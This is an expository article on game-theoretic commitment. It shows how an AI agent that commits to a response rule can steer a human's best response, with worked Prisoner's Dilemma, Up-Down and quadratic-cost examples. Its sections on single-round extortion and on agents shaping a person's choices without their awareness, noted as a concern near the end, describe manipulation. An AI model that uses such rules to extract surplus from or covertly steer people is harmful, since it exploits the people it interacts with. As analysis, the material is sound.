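# Choosing Actions or Choosing Rules: How an AI Agent's Commitment Changes a Human Opponent's Best Response

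## Choosing an action and choosing a rule

Game theory studies decisions whose results depend on what others decide too. Introductions to it usually have each player pick an action, such as a price, a bid or a move on a board. A player can also pick a rule that fixes in advance how it will respond to whatever the other side does, which changes the problem the other side has to solve. *Human adaptation to adaptive machines converges to game-theoretic equilibria* (Chasnov, Ratliff and Burden, 2023) reports experiments in which people played against a machine that used one approach or the other. In one experiment the machine adjusted its action, and the faster it adjusted, the better the outcome for the people. In another, with a different group, the machine adjusted its rule, and play ended up close to the machine's best outcome even though the people kept responding optimally.

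In this section, the agent is the AI system and the human is the person playing against it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is enough to show the difference between choosing an action and choosing a rule. Each player either cooperates or defects. If both cooperate, each gets 3, and if both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. They play once. The human moves first, and the agent sees that move before making its own. In the textbook version, both players choose at the same time.

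The agent can choose between two actions, cooperate and defect. It can choose among four rules, because a rule specifies an action for each of the two things the human might do.

| The agent's rule | Human's payoff from cooperating | Human's payoff from defecting | Human's best response | Agent's resulting payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 3 | 5 | Defect | 0 |
| Always defect | 0 | 1 | Defect | 1 |
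| Cooperate if and only if the human does | 3 | 1 | Cooperate | 3 |
| Cooperate if and only if the human defects | 0 | 5 | Defect | 0 |

Only "cooperate if and only if you do" makes cooperation the human's best response. It is also the rule that pays the agent most.

Now suppose the agent decides one action at a time. If the human cooperates, the agent gets 5 by defecting and 3 by cooperating. If the human defects, the agent gets 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. The agent therefore defects either way, and a human who foresees this also defects, so each gets 1. The payoffs and the order of moves are the same as before, but the agent gets 2 points fewer because it didn't settle on a response before the human moved, or because the human couldn't rely on it to keep to that response when departing from it would gain more points.

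### The terms

An action is one concrete choice. A payoff is a number that a player tries to maximize. A cost is a payoff with its sign flipped, so a player tries to minimize it. Chasnov and colleagues use costs, so a player's best point in their experiments is a minimum.

A best response is the choice that is best for a player given what the other does. The human's best response to a rule can differ from their best response to an action, even when the agent ends up doing the same thing. If the agent is going to cooperate, the human's best response is to defect, but if the agent is going to cooperate if and only if the human does, the human's best response is to cooperate, and the agent then cooperates too. Under that rule, the human could not have gotten 5 by defecting, because the agent would have defected too. An observer who saw only the moves would miss this and think the human had passed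 up 5 for 3.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices from which neither player gains by changing alone. *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict* (Myerson, 2009) gives the usual reason for caring about equilibria: if everybody believed any other prediction, at least one player would prefer to deviate from it. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium.

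A rule, or policy, is a function that gives the agent's action for each action of the human. If the agent has $k$ actions and the human has $n$, there are $k^n$ possible rules. For example, if two shops each choose among ten prices, the shop that responds to the other's price has ten billion possible rules. When actions vary continuously, a rule is a curve.

Commitment binds a player to an action or a rule, even when departing from it would later benefit that player. The player who commits first is the leader, and the player who learns of the commitment and responds is the follower. An agent that commits to a rule is the leader because it commits before the human chooses. The term misleads people at first because this agent acts last.

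Game theory has always included rules. John von Neumann argued in 1928 that any game unfolding over time reduces to a single simultaneous choice of strategies, where a strategy is a plan for every contingency the player can observe. In this game, the agent would pick one of its four rules and the human would pick cooperate or defect at the same moment. Having the matching rule available does not help, because if the human is going to cooperate, the agent does better with "always defect", which has a payoff of 5. Every Nash equilibrium of the enlarged game ends with both players defecting. Myerson observes that von Neumann's reduction tends to suppress questions about information and timing. Both matter here, because the matching rule helps only if the agent has chosen it first and the human knows it.

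### What the agent optimises

Every agent has a policy in the sense used in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves its behaviour by trial and reward. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) matches the terms of game theory and reinforcement learning one by one, and shows that a strategy in the first is the same object as a policy in the second. The agent that chose one action at a time in the Prisoner's Dilemma was therefore following the policy "always defect", whether or not anybody had written that rule down.

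So the distinction cannot be between agents with policies and agents without them. It lies in which object the agent optimises and what it holds fixed while doing so. Write $h$ for the human's action, $a$ for the agent's, $\pi$ for a rule, and $u_H$ and $u_A$ for the two payoffs. An agent that reasons in action space takes $h$ as given and solves

$$\max_a \; u_A(h, a).$$

An agent that reasons in policy space first works out what the human will do under each rule,

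$$r(\pi) = \arg\max_h \; u_H(h, \pi(h)),$$

and then solves

$$\max_\pi \; u_A\big(r(\pi),\, \pi(r(\pi))\big).$$

The agent takes the human's action as given in the action-space problem, but in the policy-space problem the human's action depends on the agent's choice. The table above shows the policy-space calculation done by hand, with $r(\pi)$ in the fourth column and the quantity the agent maximises in the last.

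The same difference shows up in the calculus of learning. Suppose the agent adjusts some parameters $\psi$ and the human's behaviour settles at $\phi^*(\psi)$ in response. For single numbers, Garrido-Merchán's formula for the full effect on the agent's payoff of a small change in $\psi$ is

$$\frac{du_A}{d\psi} = \frac{\partial u_A}{\partial \psi} + \frac{d\phi^*}{d\psi}\,\frac{\partial u_A}{\partial \phi}.$$

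The term $\partial u_A/\partial\psi$ is the gain when the human's behavior is held fixed, and a learner that treats the human as a fixed part of the environment uses only this term. The remaining term is the gain from changing the human's behavior, which a leader includes in its calculation but a simultaneous mover does not.

In Chasnov and colleagues' first experiment, the machine followed a rule that it never chose as a rule. Its cost was $\tfrac12 m^2 + h^2 - hm$, where $m$ is the machine's action and $h$ is the human's. For any fixed $h$, this is smallest at $m = h$. The machine adjusted its action by gradient descent, repeatedly stepping in the direction that lowers the cost, and at the fastest setting each step made $m$ equal to the human's current action. Although the machine was only choosing actions, to the human it was following the rule "copy me". People responded as a leader would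 to such a follower, by moving to the point on the line $m = h$ that was best for them. An agent benefits from having a rule only if it chose that rule by considering how the human would respond.

### When the agent has to act

An agent can follow a conditional rule only if it has information about what the rule depends on. If both players choose once, simultaneously and without communicating beforehand, the agent cannot carry out "cooperate if and only if you do", because it does not know what the human chose. It can carry out only constant rules, which prescribe the same action whatever the human does, so choosing a rule is equivalent to choosing an action.

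Schelling (1980), in *The Strategy of Conflict*, first published in 1960, stated this as a condition on threats. A threat works only if the other player moves first, or if the threatener can make them do so. The condition can hold in several ways. In the simplest, which the example uses, the agent sees the human's action and then acts. A seller who quotes a price after the buyer has named a quantity is in that position.

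Continuous play also lets the human respond to the machine's rule. In Chasnov and colleagues' experiments, the human moved a cursor for 20 or 40 seconds while the computer kept recalculating the machine's action and a bar showed the human's current cost. Neither player moved first in the ordinary sense, but the machine reacted to every shift of the cursor during the trial. The human could therefore learn how cost varied with position once the machine's reaction was included, and settle where it was lowest.

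Repeated play gives the agent a third way to respond to the human's choices. Even when both players choose simultaneously in each round, the agent can base its choice on what the human did in earlier rounds, as tit-for-tat does by copying the human's last move. The human then weighs the gain available now against the agent's response in the next round, so this approach depends on there being a next round.

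Schelling adds a workaround for a player who must move first or at the same time as the other side. The player can demand that the other side promise what it will do, and make the threat depend on that promise, which then serves as the other side's first move. This works only if the other side can make a binding promise, which is often the obstacle. In Schelling's example, a holdup man whose rich victim is carrying no money gets nothing unless he can take a hostage while he waits for payment.

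In all of these arrangements, the human also has to know or learn the rule before choosing an action. Garrido-Merchán writes that a player is not a leader if the follower cannot observe its policy. How an agent makes its rule known and believable is a large subject of its own.

### Where the idea came from

In 1934, the German economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described a leader and a follower in *Marktform und Gleichgewicht* (Market Structure and Equilibrium). Both are firms choosing how much to produce. The leader commits to an output, knowing that the follower will observe it and then produce whatever is most profitable. The outcome is now called a Stackelberg equilibrium. Once the follower has responded, the leader would like to cut its output a little, but its advantage depends on being unable to. The leader commits to a single quantity, not to a rule that makes its output depend on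 what the follower does.

Schelling wrote that an ordinary commitment fixes a course of action and amounts to having the first move, while a threat is conditional: it "fixes a course of reaction" and is a commitment to a strategy for moving second. He used "threat" for an announcement that one will do something one would prefer not to do when the time comes, which is why it requires commitment. If one would do it anyway, no commitment is needed, and he suggested calling the announcement a warning.

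By that standard, the matching rule in the Prisoner's Dilemma is half warning and half promise. "If you defect, I will defect" is a warning, since the agent prefers 1 to 0 and would defect anyway. "If you cooperate, I will cooperate" is a promise, because keeping it means accepting 3 when defecting would give the agent 5. Schelling discusses a game with the same structure (its payoffs are 2, 1, 0 and −1) and likewise concludes that if the players move in turn, the second player must be able to make a promise, and that promise must be conditional on what the first player does.

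In other games, the second mover has to bind himself to the punishing half of his rule, because that is the half he would rather not carry out. In one of Schelling's examples, the first mover can take an option that gives him 2 and the second mover 1, provided the second mover then acts in his own interest. The second mover announces that he will answer that option with a move that gives both of them 0. If the first mover believes this, he takes his other option and gets 1.

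Schelling also gave a test for whether a conditional commitment is worth making. It must give the agent a higher payoff than either moving first or moving second without a commitment. The matching rule passes this test in the Prisoner's Dilemma because it gets the agent 3, while moving first gets at most 1 and moving second uncommitted gets 1. Myerson credits the book with much of the later growth of non-cooperative game theory. He cites John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten, two of the theory's founders, who wrote that Schelling was the first to point out how much the ability to make firm commitments matters.

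Engineers came to rules through control theory. Control engineers usually design functions from measurements to actions, as in a thermostat, and around 1980 the control theorist Yu-Chi Ho and his colleagues asked what happens when the thing being measured is another decision-maker. Ho, Luh and Muralidharan (1981) and Ho, Luh and Olsder (1982) studied leaders who announce a function of the follower's action. *A No-Regret Framework for Adaptive Incentive Design* (2026) traces the view of an incentive as a feedback mechanism to Ho's work. These games became known as reverse Stackelberg games, and a reverse Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when the leader commits to its best rule and the follower responds to it. According to *Optimal Functional Incentives for Control* (2026), work in the 1980s showed that a leader could often induce the response it wanted with an affine rule, whose graph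 is a straight line when each player controls one number.

*Incentive Design and Utility Learning via Energy Disaggregation* (2013) states the problem these engineers were trying to solve. The leader first finds the pair of actions, one for each player, that it likes best, ignoring the follower's preferences. It then looks for a rule that makes the follower's action in that pair the follower's best response, and that answers this action with the leader's action in the pair. If such a rule exists, the leader gets its preferred outcome while the follower does the best it can for itself under the rule.

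In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent's favourite outcome is to defect while the human cooperates, which gives the agent a payoff of 5. No rule can produce this outcome, because the rule would have to answer cooperation with defection. A human who cooperated would then get 0, while one who defected would get at least 1 whatever the agent did, so the human would do better to defect. The best a rule can get the agent is mutual cooperation. In the game that Chasnov and colleagues gave their subjects, however, a straight-line rule can produce the agent's favourite outcome.

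## How much more a committed rule can win

An agent's gain from commitment depends on whether it can commit to a single action, a set of probabilities over actions, or a rule that sets its action based on the human's. In the game below, each kind of commitment is worth a different amount. The agent chooses Up or Down, and the human chooses Left or Right. Each cell lists the agent's payoff first, then the human's.

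| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| **Down** | 1, 0 | 3, 1 |

The agent gains 2 if the human plays Right instead of Left, and 1 if the agent itself plays Up instead of Down. These gains are independent, so the agent's best outcome is Up-Right, where the human's payoff is 0.

### One game, four results

If both choose at the same time, the agent chooses Up. The human's best response to Up is Left, so the agent gets 2. These choices are the only Nash equilibrium. The outcome is the same if the agent sees the human's action first but hasn't committed to a rule. The agent would answer either action with Up, so a human who foresees that still picks Left.

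Suppose instead that the agent commits to Down and the human knows it. The human's best response is now Right, and the agent gets 3. The commitment must be binding, because once the human has chosen Right, the agent could get 4 by switching to Up.

The agent does better still by committing to probabilities. Let it choose Up with probability $p$. The human then expects $p$ from Left and $1-p$ from Right, so Right is better as long as $p$ is below one half. The agent's payoff when the human picks Right is

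$$4p + 3(1-p) = 3 + p,$$

so it wants $p$ as high as possible. At $p = \tfrac12$ the human is indifferent. If the human settles the tie in the agent's favour, as the literature usually assumes, the agent gets 3.5. Garrido-Merchán, who works through the same game, writes that a leader limited to deterministic policies captures none of the gain from 2 to 3.5. That is a slip, since committing to Down already captures 1 of the 1.5 points.

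Now suppose the agent sees the human's action before it acts and can commit to a rule. It commits to playing Down if the human plays Left. If the human plays Right, it will play Up 99% of the time and Down 1% of the time. The human gets 0 from Left and an average of 0.01 from Right, so the human picks Right, and the agent gets an average of 3.99. By making the 1% smaller, the agent can get as close as it likes to 4, its highest payoff in the game.

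| What the agent commits to | Human's best response | Agent's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Left | 2 | 1 |
| Down | Right | 3 | 1 |
| Up or Down with equal probability | Right, tied with Left | 3.5 | 0.5 |
| Down after Left; Up after Right, 99% of the time | Right | 3.99 | 0.01 |

The human picks a best response in every row but gets almost nothing in the last. They can always get at least 0.5 against fixed probabilities, because either $p$ or $1-p$ is at least one half. The rule removes that guarantee by making Left worthless to the human without increasing the payoff from Right. It works only if the human expects the agent to play Down after Left, even though the agent never has to do so. If the human expected Up after Left, Left would be worth 1 to them.

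### The limit for deterministic rules

The agent got close to its favourite outcome here, but in the Prisoner's Dilemma no rule could produce the outcome it liked best. A single condition separates the two cases. Take a deterministic rule, one that gives a definite action for each thing the human might do, and assume that an indifferent human picks what the agent prefers. The agent can then induce the outcome in which the human plays $h^*$ and the agent plays $a^*$ exactly when

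$$u_H(h^*, a^*) \;\ge\; \max_{h \neq h^*}\, \min_{a}\, u_H(h, a).$$

In words, the outcome must give the human at least what the human could secure with any other action against the harshest reply.

The proof has two halves. Suppose the condition holds. Let the agent answer $h^*$ with $a^*$ and answer every other action with whatever hurts the human most. No other action then pays the human more than $h^*$, so $h^*$ is a best response. Now suppose the condition fails. Then the human has some other action that pays more than $u_H(h^*, a^*)$ even after the harshest reply. Whatever the rule prescribes after that action, the human prefers it to $h^*$, and no rule can make $h^*$ a best response. (The argument assumes finitely many actions, so that a harshest reply exists.)

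Including $h^*$ in the maximum would change nothing, because the harshest reply to $h^*$ gives the human no more than $a^*$ does. The right-hand side is therefore the human's security level, the payoff the human can guarantee however the agent acts. The agent can induce any outcome that gives the human at least this much.

The human's security level depends on what the agent can see. In the Up-Down game, a human who tosses a coin to choose between Left and Right guarantees an average payoff of 0.5 if the agent cannot see the result. If the agent sees the human's action before replying, it can answer Left with Down and Right with Up, which lowers the guarantee to 0. Every outcome in the table, including Up-Right, gives the human at least 0.

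The condition doesn't depend on the agent's own payoffs. A punishment that would greatly reduce the agent's payoff works as well as one that would barely reduce it, because a human who responds optimally never triggers either. The agent has to be bound to the rule because it could otherwise avoid a punishment that hurts itself.

The deterministic rule "Down after Left, Up after Right", however, gives the human 0 either way, so the agent's payoff depends on how the human breaks the tie. The agent gets 4 if the human picks Right and 1 if the human picks Left. The 1% chance of Down after Right is there only to break that tie. If the condition holds with strict inequality, the agent doesn't need a favourable tie.

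In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the human's security level is 1, because a human who defects gets at least that much. The agent's favourite outcome gives the human 0, which is below that level. The other three outcomes meet it, and they give the agent 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 when only the agent cooperates. The most a deterministic rule can get the agent is therefore 3.

### Extortion in a single round

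Under the matching rule ("cooperate if and only if you do"), a human who cooperates gets 3, which is 2 more than they could secure by defecting. An agent can take some of that surplus by randomising its reply to cooperation. A deterministic rule cannot, because its only other reply to cooperation is defection, which leaves the human with less than they could secure by defecting.

Babajanyan, Melkikh and Allahverdyan (2019), in *Leadership scenarios in prisoner's dilemma game*, study a rule that always answers defection with defection and answers cooperation with cooperation only some of the time. Call that probability $q$. With the payoffs used here, a human who cooperates expects $3q$, and a human who defects gets 1. Cooperation is the better choice whenever $q$ exceeds one third. The agent's expected payoff from a cooperating human is

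$$3q + 5(1-q) = 5 - 2q,$$

which rises as $q$ falls.

| How often the agent returns cooperation | Human's payoff | Agent's payoff | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| 50% | 1.5 | 4 | 5.5 |
| 40% | 1.2 | 4.2 | 5.4 |
| 34% | 1.02 | 4.32 | 5.34 |

As $q$ approaches one third, the agent's payoff approaches $13/3$ (about 4.33) and the human's approaches 1, the payoff from mutual defection. This is extortion in a single round, because the human does slightly better by going along than by refusing, while the agent keeps nearly all the gain. It also lowers the combined payoff, since the agent gains at most 4/3 compared with the matching rule while the human loses up to 2. Babajanyan and colleagues show that some equal arrangement always produces a larger total than the exploiting one.

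They derive the limit of $13/3$ by maximising the agent's expected payoff subject to the human getting more than the human can guarantee. Randomising the punishment would not help, because no mixture of replies hurts the human more than the single harshest one, so the human can still guarantee 1. The agent does gain by randomising its reply to cooperation, which allows any weighted average of mutual cooperation, where each gets 3, and the outcome where the agent gets 5 and the human 0. The average that gives the human 1 gives the agent $13/3$.

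For payoffs like these, the result is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no arrangement would make both players better off. But when the payoff for defecting against a cooperator is more than twice the payoff for mutual cooperation (with the lone cooperator's payoff set to zero), both players can gain if the human defects some of the time by agreement and the agent does the opposite of whatever the human does. The agent then has to tell an agreed defection from a breach, and Babajanyan and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the scheme hard to manage.

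They also argue that an agent is more likely to keep to the extortionate rule than to the fair, matching one. Once the human has cooperated, an agent following the matching rule could gain 2 by defecting. Near the extortionate limit, it would gain only 2/3 on average, so a smaller loss of reputation is enough to deter it. But cheating on the extortionate rule is harder to spot, because the human should expect the agent to answer cooperation with defection about two times in three. Under the matching rule, a single such defection proves that the agent cheated.

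Babajanyan and colleagues give the real example of a policy that pays officials a bonus to discourage bribery. The government can keep paying or stop, and the official can stay honest or take bribes. The official is in the agent's position when he takes bribes rarely enough that the government still does better by paying than by stopping. They report that Armenia's government never withdrew the extra pay, and that the policy limited corruption without ending it. They did not fit the model to data, so the case illustrates the model's structure more than it supports the theory.

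The model's weak point is its assumption that people always accept the extortionate rule. With $q$ just above one third, a human who defects gives up almost nothing and lowers the agent's payoff by about 3.3 points. Babajanyan and colleagues expect real people to reject such terms, as they often reject very unequal splits in experiments. If people always accept the matching rule, they must accept the extortionate rule more than 60% of the time for it to give the agent more than 3 points on average.

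### Committing to probabilities

A mixed strategy is a fixed set of probabilities over actions. It requires less of the agent than a rule does, because the agent doesn't need to see what the human has done. The human has to know the probabilities but must not see which action the agent has drawn.

Committing to a mixture helps the agent only while the human doesn't know which action it will produce. In *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, Conitzer (2016) uses the Up-Down game, with each of the agent's payoffs lowered by 1, to show that committing to a mixture differs from randomly choosing an action to commit to. If the agent tosses a coin and then shows the human the result, the human responds to Up with Left and to Down with Right. In the game above, the agent would then get 2 half the time and 3 the other half, which is worse than committing to Down. Security patrols can benefit from a mixture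 because an attacker can learn how often guards visit each gate of an airport without knowing where they are today. Conitzer notes that researchers have applied the theory to several real security problems of this kind.

A diagram can show exactly how a mixture differs from a rule. *From simultaneous to leader–follower play in direct reciprocity* considers a player who sees the other's current move, and represents that player's rule as a point in a square. The two coordinates are the player's probabilities of cooperating after the other cooperates and after the other defects. The four corners are the four deterministic rules of the Prisoner's Dilemma.

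The same square works for the Up-Down game. Let $x$ be the probability that the agent plays Up after Left, and $y$ the probability that it plays Up after Right. The human gets $x$ from Left and $1-y$ from Right, so the human picks Right whenever $x + y < 1$, which gives the agent $3 + y$. A mixed strategy uses the same probability whatever the human does, so it lies on the diagonal $x = y$, where the human picks Right only if $y$ is below one half. A rule can set $x$ to 0 and raise $y$ almost to 1.

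In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the agent gains nothing by committing to cooperate with a fixed probability. The human's best response to any such probability is to defect, so the agent can get a payoff of no more than 1.

Conitzer also describes a method that he and Tuomas Sandholm published in 2006 for finding the best mixture in any two-player game with a finite table of payoffs. For each human action, the method considers the mixtures to which that action is a best response and finds the one with the highest payoff for the agent. It then picks the best of these results. In the Up-Down game, Left is a best response when $p$ is at least one half, and the best such mixture is Up for certain, worth 2. Right is a best response when $p$ is at most one half, and the best such mixture is worth 3.5. Finding the mixture for each action is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers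 solve quickly even when it is large. Nobody knows a comparably fast method for finding a Nash equilibrium.

Committing to a single action can backfire, as announcing "rock" does in rock-paper-scissors, but committing to the best mixture of actions does not. If the agent commits to its part of any Nash equilibrium, the human's part is still a best response, so the agent gets at least its equilibrium payoff when ties go its way. von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a version that also covers unfavourable ties. They show that the leader's possible payoffs, as a set, are at least as high as its Nash equilibrium payoffs. The same holds against correlated equilibria, in which the players follow advice from a shared random signal. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

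### Why the best mixture is fragile

If the agent commits to Down, it gets 3 and the human clearly prefers Right. The agent can therefore raise its payoff by playing Up a small fraction of the time, without changing the human's response. It does best by increasing that fraction until the human is indifferent between Left and Right, since any more Up would make the human switch to Left.

The same reasoning explains a result in *On the commitment value and commitment optimal strategies in bimatrix games* (2016). Except in games with special coincidences among the payoffs, if the agent's best commitment, mixtures included, is a single action, that action and the human's best response form a Nash equilibrium. Otherwise the agent would prefer another action against that response and could improve its commitment by mixing in a little of that action. So if the best commitment gives the agent a higher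 payoff than every Nash equilibrium, it must be a mixture. Committing to a single action can also give a higher payoff than every Nash equilibrium, as Down does with 3 against 2, but some mixture then gives an even higher one.

Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, prove that an optimal commitment that randomises is almost always unstable, meaning that the human has another best response that gives the agent a strictly lower payoff. If the human's payoffs are fixed and the agent's are drawn at random from a continuous distribution, then with probability 1 the agent has a unique optimal commitment, which is either a single action or an unstable mixture. If the human's payoffs are random too, then with probability 1 a single-action optimum is stable.

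The proof divides the agent's possible mixtures into regions, one for each human action, containing the mixtures to which that action is a best response. Within each region, the agent's payoff is linear in the probabilities, so it is highest at a corner. A corner where the agent mixes actions lies on a border between regions, where the human is indifferent between two actions. The agent would also be indifferent between those two only if its payoffs satisfied an exact equation, which has zero probability when payoffs are drawn at random.

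One of their worked examples gives the human the same payoffs as in the Up-Down game. If the agent's payoffs are $a$ and $b$ in the top row and $c$ and $d$ in the bottom row, an optimal even mixture is stable only if $a - b + c - d = 0$. Here the sum is $2 - 4 + 1 - 3 = -4$, so the commitment worth 3.5 is unstable. If the human breaks the tie by picking Left, the agent gets 1.5.

Bulinski and colleagues show that when payoffs vary widely, two tied best responses seldom give the agent nearly the same payoff. The tie would matter little if they did. If the agent's payoffs are uniform between $-W$ and $W$, the probability that the optimum is a mixture and the two payoffs differ by at most $\Delta$ is at most a constant times $\Delta/W$, where the constant depends on how many actions the players have.

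These theorems apply to payoffs drawn at random, and real games can have structure that random ones lack. In a zero-sum game, for example, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every optimal commitment is stable, because two responses that give the human the same payoff also give the agent the same payoff.

In almost every game, the agent can get nearly the same payoff from a nearby mixture without relying on the human to break a tie in its favour. Bulinski and colleagues explain that this follows from an earlier result by von Stengel and Zamir. If the agent plays Up 49% of the time, the human gets 0.51 from Right and 0.49 from Left, so the human picks Right and the agent gets 3.49. But a human who overestimates the chance of Up by just over one percentage point picks Left, and the agent gets 1.49.

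A safer commitment makes the human prefer Right by a larger margin. If the agent commits to playing Up with 40% probability, the margin is 0.2 and the agent gets 3.4. Bulinski and colleagues recommend methods that build in such a margin by assuming that the human may choose any response within some distance of the best one, including the one that is worst for the agent.

Rules that respond to the human's action offer a better trade-off than mixtures between the agent's payoff and the strength of the human's preference. A mixture that gets the agent 3.5 leaves the human indifferent. The agent can also get 3.5 by always playing Down after Left and playing Up half the time after Right, and the human then prefers Right by half a point. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the human prefers cooperating by 2 points under the matching rule, and the agent gains two thirds of a point for each point it takes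 off that margin. In the first game, however, the agent does worse under the rule if the human plays Left anyway, getting 1 instead of the 1.5 it would get under the even mixture.

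## How a rule changes the human's best response

In the games above, the human picked one of two actions, and a rule changed which one was better for them. When the human can choose any number on a scale, such as a price or a cursor position, a rule changes how fast their cost rises or falls as they change that number. The human's action is again $h$ and the agent's is $m$, and their costs are $c_H(h,m)$ and $c_M(h,m)$, with $M$ for "machine".

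### The leverage term

If the agent holds $m$ fixed, the human adjusts $h$ until a small further change makes no difference to their cost:

$$\frac{\partial c_H}{\partial h} = 0.$$

Now suppose that the agent follows a rule $m = \pi(h)$. When the human moves, the agent moves too, so the human minimises $c_H(h, \pi(h))$. By the chain rule, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\partial c_H}{\partial h} + \pi'(h)\,\frac{\partial c_H}{\partial m} = 0.$$

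The added term is the agent's leverage. It is the slope of the rule, or how far the agent's action $m$ moves for each unit the human's action moves, multiplied by how much the human's cost changes for each unit $m$ moves. If the slope is zero, the agent has no leverage because the rule is just a fixed action. The agent also has no leverage if the human's cost doesn't depend on $m$, however steep the rule is.

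*Information Structure, Stackelberg Games, and Incentive Controllability* (Ho, Luh and Muralidharan, 1981) gives an example in which a single number measures how much the leader's action matters to the follower. That number appears in the denominator of the leader's rule, so the leader has to react more strongly to the follower as the number shrinks, and no rule works when it is zero.

### The quadratic game

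The game that Chasnov and colleagues gave their subjects has the costs

$$c_H = \tfrac12 h^2 + \tfrac{7}{30}m^2 - \tfrac13 hm + \tfrac{2}{15}h - \tfrac{22}{75}m + \tfrac{12}{125},$$

$$c_M = \tfrac12 m^2 + h^2 - hm.$$

They chose the coefficients so that the different equilibria would fall at different points. The human's cost reaches its minimum of zero at $h = 0.1$, $m = 0.7$, and the agent's does at $(0, 0)$. The human moved a cursor between $-1$ at the left edge of the window and $+1$ at the right edge.

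The derivatives of the human's cost are

$$\frac{\partial c_H}{\partial h} = h - \tfrac13 m + \tfrac{2}{15}, \qquad \frac{\partial c_H}{\partial m} = \tfrac{7}{15}m - \tfrac13 h - \tfrac{22}{75}.$$

The human's best response to a fixed $m$ is therefore $h = \tfrac13 m - \tfrac{2}{15}$. The agent's best response to a fixed $h$ is $m = h$. Both equations hold only at $(-0.2, -0.2)$, which is the Nash equilibrium.

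Now let the agent follow the straight-line rule $m = Lh$, whose slope is $L$. Putting $m = Lh$ and $\pi'(h) = L$ into the human's condition gives

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{15}L^2 - \tfrac23 L + 1\right)h = \tfrac{22}{75}L - \tfrac{2}{15},$$

and multiplying both sides by 75 gives the human's best response to the rule:

$$h = \frac{22L - 10}{35L^2 - 50L + 75}.$$

The denominator is positive for every $L$, so this is always a minimum of the human's cost. The numerator is zero when $L = 5/11$, so the human chooses $h = 0$, the rule gives $m = 0$, and the agent gets its favourite outcome. With a slope of 0.25, the human would choose about $-0.07$, and with a slope of 0.75, about $0.11$. The agent's cost under the rule is $\tfrac12\left[(L-1)^2 + 1\right]h^2$, which is zero only when $h = 0$, so no other slope does as well.

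The leverage term shows why this slope works. At $(0,0)$, the human's cost falls by $2/15$ (about 0.133) for each unit that $h$ falls, so they would like to move left. Their cost rises by $22/75$ (about 0.293) for each unit that the agent's action $m$ falls. Under the rule, each unit the human moves left lowers $m$ by $5/11$ of a unit, which raises their cost by $\tfrac{5}{11}\times\tfrac{22}{75} = \tfrac{2}{15}$. To first order, this cancels the gain from moving.

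If the agent held $m$ at 0 whatever the human did, the human would choose $h = -0.133$ and have a loss of 0.087. Under the rule, $m$ also ends up at 0, but the human chooses $h = 0$ and has a loss of 0.096.

The human doesn't have to know that there is a rule. Subjects in the experiments saw only their cost bar, not the agent's action. With a slope of $5/11$, the human's cost is

$$c_H = 0.096 + \tfrac{48}{121}h^2,$$

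so a person who just tries to make the bar as short as possible ends up at $h = 0$. Chasnov (2024), in *Dynamics of Multi-Agent Learning Under Bounded Rationality*, raises the concern that highly capable AI systems may find ways to influence people without their realising it.

### What each player pays

The two cost functions give the cost of every outcome.

| Outcome | $h$ | $m$ | Human's cost | Agent's cost |
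|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | −0.20 | −0.20 | 0.144 | 0.020 |
| Agent commits to its best action | −0.16 | −0.08 | 0.108 | 0.016 |
| Agent commits to its best rule | 0 | 0 | 0.096 | 0 |
| Human leads and the agent copies | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Consistent conjectures | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.060 | 0.043 |
| Human's favourite outcome | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.185 |

Committing to an action lowers the agent's cost by a fifth from its Nash equilibrium level, and committing to a rule lowers it to zero. The human's cost also falls, from 0.144 to 0.096. In the Up-Down game, by contrast, the agent's best rule left the human with almost no payoff.

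Whether the rule hurts the human depends on what it is compared with. Chasnov and colleagues say their third experiment, in which the agent adjusted the slope, improved the agent's cost at the human's expense. That experiment started from the rule $m = h$, under which the human in effect leads and has a cost of 0.080. Moving from there to the agent's favourite outcome raises the human's cost by 0.016 and lowers the agent's by 0.020.

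The row for consistent conjectures shows that an agent can consider the human's reactions and still do badly. A conjecture is a player's estimate of how the other player's action changes when its own does. In a consistent conjectural variations equilibrium, each player's conjecture matches the other's actual rule, and each rule is optimal given the conjecture. The agent treats the slope of the human's rule as fixed, although that slope depends on the agent's own rule, and the agent's cost is more than twice its cost at the Nash equilibrium.

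The row for the agent's best rule shows the reverse Stackelberg equilibrium. The preprint's formal definition of this equilibrium has a misprint in equation 16a, where $c_H$ should be $c_M$. As printed, the equation would have the agent pick the rule that minimises the human's cost, and play would end at the human's favourite outcome. The calculations elsewhere in the supplement use the agent's cost.

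### A line that touches the contour

The same result has a geometric explanation. With $h$ on one axis and $m$ on the other, the points where the human's cost is 0.096, the same as at $(0,0)$, form an ellipse around the human's favourite outcome. The human prefers every point inside the ellipse to $(0,0)$ and likes every point outside it less.

A rule is also a curve on this plot, and the human can choose any point on it. If the rule cuts through the ellipse, the human will choose a point inside it. The line $m = \tfrac{5}{11}h$ touches the ellipse at $(0,0)$ and stays outside it everywhere else, so $(0,0)$ is the best point the human can reach.

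For any target $(h^*, m^*)$, the slope of the tangent line is

$$L = -\,\frac{\partial c_H/\partial h}{\partial c_H/\partial m}$$

with both derivatives taken at the target, and the rule is $m = m^* + L(h - h^*)$. The agent's own cost doesn't appear in the formula. Zheng and Basar (1982), in *Existence and derivation of optimal affine incentive schemes for Stackelberg games*, who worked out this geometric argument, observe that the leader can aim for any outcome it considers favourable, whether or not it minimises the leader's cost.

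The agent could, for example, aim for $h = 0.15$, $m = 0.25$. The derivatives there are 0.2 and about $-0.227$, which give a slope of $15/17$. The human's cost would be 0.056 and the agent's about 0.016. Both would do better than at the Nash equilibrium or when the human leads.

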